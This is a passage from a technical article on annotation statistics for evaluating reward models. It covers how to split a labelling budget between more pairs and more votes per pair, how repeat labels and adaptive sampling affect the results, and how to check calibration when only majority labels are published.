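| 90–10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Averaging over more pairs doesn't reduce these numbers. A perfect model also looks worse on disputed pairs than on clear ones, which could lead a developer to think it handles disagreement badly.

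For a nearly even pair, measuring π to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 votes. A unanimous vote from a small panel doesn't show that people in general agree, since five annotators will be unanimous 17% of the time on a pair that splits the population 70–30.

Some noise remains even in ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, split each item's votes into two halves of 50. The halves' label distributions differed by an average of 0.158, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over the three labels. An LLM judge's predictions differed from one half by 0.458, about three times as much.

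That comparison slightly favors the judge. The difference between the two halves includes sampling noise from both, whereas a perfect prediction would differ from one half only by that half's noise, about 0.158/√2, or 0.11. The judge's error was therefore about four times this minimum.

### Repeat labels: does each person agree with herself?

Even 100 votes don't show whether people have different tastes or whether each person wavers. Lail separates three sources of uncertainty about the next score that an item x will receive, given the labels D collected so far:

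Var(y | x, D) = σ̄² + E[τ² | D] + Var(m | D)

Here y is the new score. The *within-annotator* variance, σ̄², is how much one person's scores would vary if she rated the same item repeatedly. The *between-annotator* variance, τ², is how much people's average scores differ. Var(m | D) is the remaining uncertainty about the population's mean score, m, and is the only variance that shrinks with more labels.

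If each person scores an item once, each score combines that person's settled view with a chance deviation. The variance of the scores across people then estimates τ² + σ̄², and the two terms cannot be estimated separately from these scores alone.

The same problem affects votes. Suppose 60% of votes favour A. It could be that 60% of people would always choose A and the rest would always choose B, or that everyone chooses A with probability 0.60 each time. We couldn't distinguish these cases even if a million people voted once each. If they voted twice, all of them would repeat their choice in the first case, but only 52% would in the second.

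The distinction between stable differences in taste and wavering matters to a developer deciding whether to build a personalised model, because such a model could predict only the differences in taste. It doesn't matter for predicting the next vote.

A few hundred repeat labels are enough to estimate a dataset's average disagreement rate. Suppose different people disagree on 48% of pairs and the same person disagrees with her own earlier label on 30%. If the developer measures each rate on 200 pairs, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. Repeat labels don't show how often annotators miss a latent correct label. Estimating that requires further assumptions, like those of Hanada and Futami.

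Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using repeats to check individual annotators. In their model, an annotator considers a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even a careful annotator sometimes fails to repeat her choice, with probability δ/2. Her two labels therefore match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.10, a fully careful annotator agrees with herself 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time.

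The usual alternative is to have an expert check some of the labels. Liu and colleagues calculate that this would take 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three preference datasets, even under optimistic assumptions. Most of the pairs are close, so a disagreement with the expert is weak evidence of carelessness. Repeats usually gave a reliable answer with fewer checks.

But the matching rate depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so it can't distinguish an attentive person who wavers from a careless one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 68.0% of the time. If δ were zero, they would have chosen at random on 64% of the pairs, which is hard to believe of people comparing answers to their own questions. The test also misses an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either, because she would repeat her choice every time.

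### More pairs or more votes per pair?

Suppose a developer can collect 2,000 votes. Her model gives A a probability of 0.70 on every pair. Half the pairs split 70–30 in favour of A, a quarter split 60–40 in favour of B, and everyone prefers A on the remaining quarter. The true calibration error is zero and the average squared distance is 0.045. The table shows how precisely she could measure each.

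| Votes per pair | Pairs | Standard error of the observed frequency | Standard error of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 points | cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.0070 |
| 5 | 400 | 1.4 points | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.8 points | 0.0050 |
| 50 | 40 | 3.5 points | 0.0079 |

For calibration, one vote per pair is best, because a second vote on the same pair partly repeats the first. The squared distance needs at least two votes per pair, but five to ten work better here. Five votes give ten products of two votes, which reduces the noise considerably. With 50 votes per pair, there are only 40 pairs, too few to represent the dataset.

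One vote per pair is also best for finding the more accurate of two models. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Don't Label Twice* for large budgets, assuming that each pair has a correct label and that annotators are right more often than not. If annotators are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. A model with a true lead of 10 points would lead by 4.0 points on single labels and 5.7 points on majority labels. The lead grows by a factor of 1.42, but the same number of votes covers only a third as many pairs, which increases the chance variation by a factor of 1.73.

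The correct label can also be defined as the choice most of the population would make, so the theorem applies to preferences. It can fail if labelling mistakes favour the worse model, or if new items are expensive. Prompts and responses usually cost little compared with annotators' time, so the second exception seldom matters for preference pairs.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for accuracy. In its simulations, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of five distributions fitted to real data. For total variation, the distance used in Baan's distribution error, the best number was between 40 and 240 ratings per item, with only 250 to 1,000 ratings in total. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. In *Building better AI benchmarks*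 (2026), Korn and Welty, who both worked on *Forest vs Tree*, say that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

The largest of these numbers is a poor choice for developers. With 140 ratings per item and a budget of 1,000 ratings, the simulated benchmark has about seven items. Seven can be enough in the simulation because the worse model's answers are perturbed on every item. A real reward model might fail only on refusals, and seven pairs might not include a refusal.

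The simulated models also gave several sampled answers per item instead of a probability, so with extra ratings, the model was also measured more precisely. A reward model outputs a probability directly and wouldn't gain from this. When the researchers looked at confidence intervals instead of significance tests, the intervals for total variation were narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item.

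The number of annotators matters as well as the number of votes. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated such simulations but tracked who gave each rating. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored this grouping and 2,500 when they accounted for it. Ten people who label 200 pairs each therefore provide less information about a population than 2,000 people who label one pair each.

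### Which pairs should get extra votes?

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion. This helps if the aim is to estimate the split on each pair, but the number of votes a pair already has can matter more. With m votes, the expected squared error of a pair's vote share is π(1 − π)/m, so one more vote reduces it by π(1 − π)/(m(m + 1)). The reduction is 0.008 for an evenly split pair with five votes and 0.045 for a 90–10 pair with one vote.

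Lail tested several rules for choosing which tenth of a set of ChaosNLI items should get more labels. The items started with between zero and ten labels each. Choosing the items where the judge's prediction was most uncertain removed 8.2 units of error, about the same as choosing at random (8.3). Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The best version of Lail's method, which estimates gaps in the judge's knowledge, removed 15.0. That 0.7-unit advantage over choosing the items with the fewest labels is too small to justify the extra work.

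*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts a panel's votes from those already seen, found that spreading a budget of votes across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings tested. On three datasets, the first extra vote on an item improved the predictions about three times as much as the second.

Extra votes can bias a dataset-wide score if the developer collects them only where annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A in a pair, and she collects three more votes only if the first two differ. A's vote share will then average about 75% instead of 70%. She should compute dataset-wide scores using only the initial votes that every pair received.

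### When only majority labels are available

If a dataset publishes only the majority of three votes, a developer can convert each of the model's probabilities into the probability that A wins such a vote:

f²(3 − 2f)

This turns 0.70 into 0.78. If the model predicts every pair's split correctly, the converted probabilities will be calibrated against the majority labels. The model that gives 0.70 to both 90–10 and 50–50 pairs will fail this check, because A wins only 74% of the majority votes. The check can reveal an error that ECE on single votes misses. Passing it doesn't prove the predictions are right, and the check works only if the three annotators were a random sample.

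The developer would do better to ask for the individual votes. Pandita and colleagues note that dataset creators commonly collect three to five labels per item and combine them before release, so the votes may still exist. The developer should also ask for anonymous annotator identifiers, which would show how many people cast the votes.

Otherwise she can collect new votes on a random sample of the pairs, as Baan and colleagues recommend for at least a small test set. With two votes on each of 500 pairs, she could detect a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The result would apply to the new annotators, whose preferences may differ from those of the original ones.
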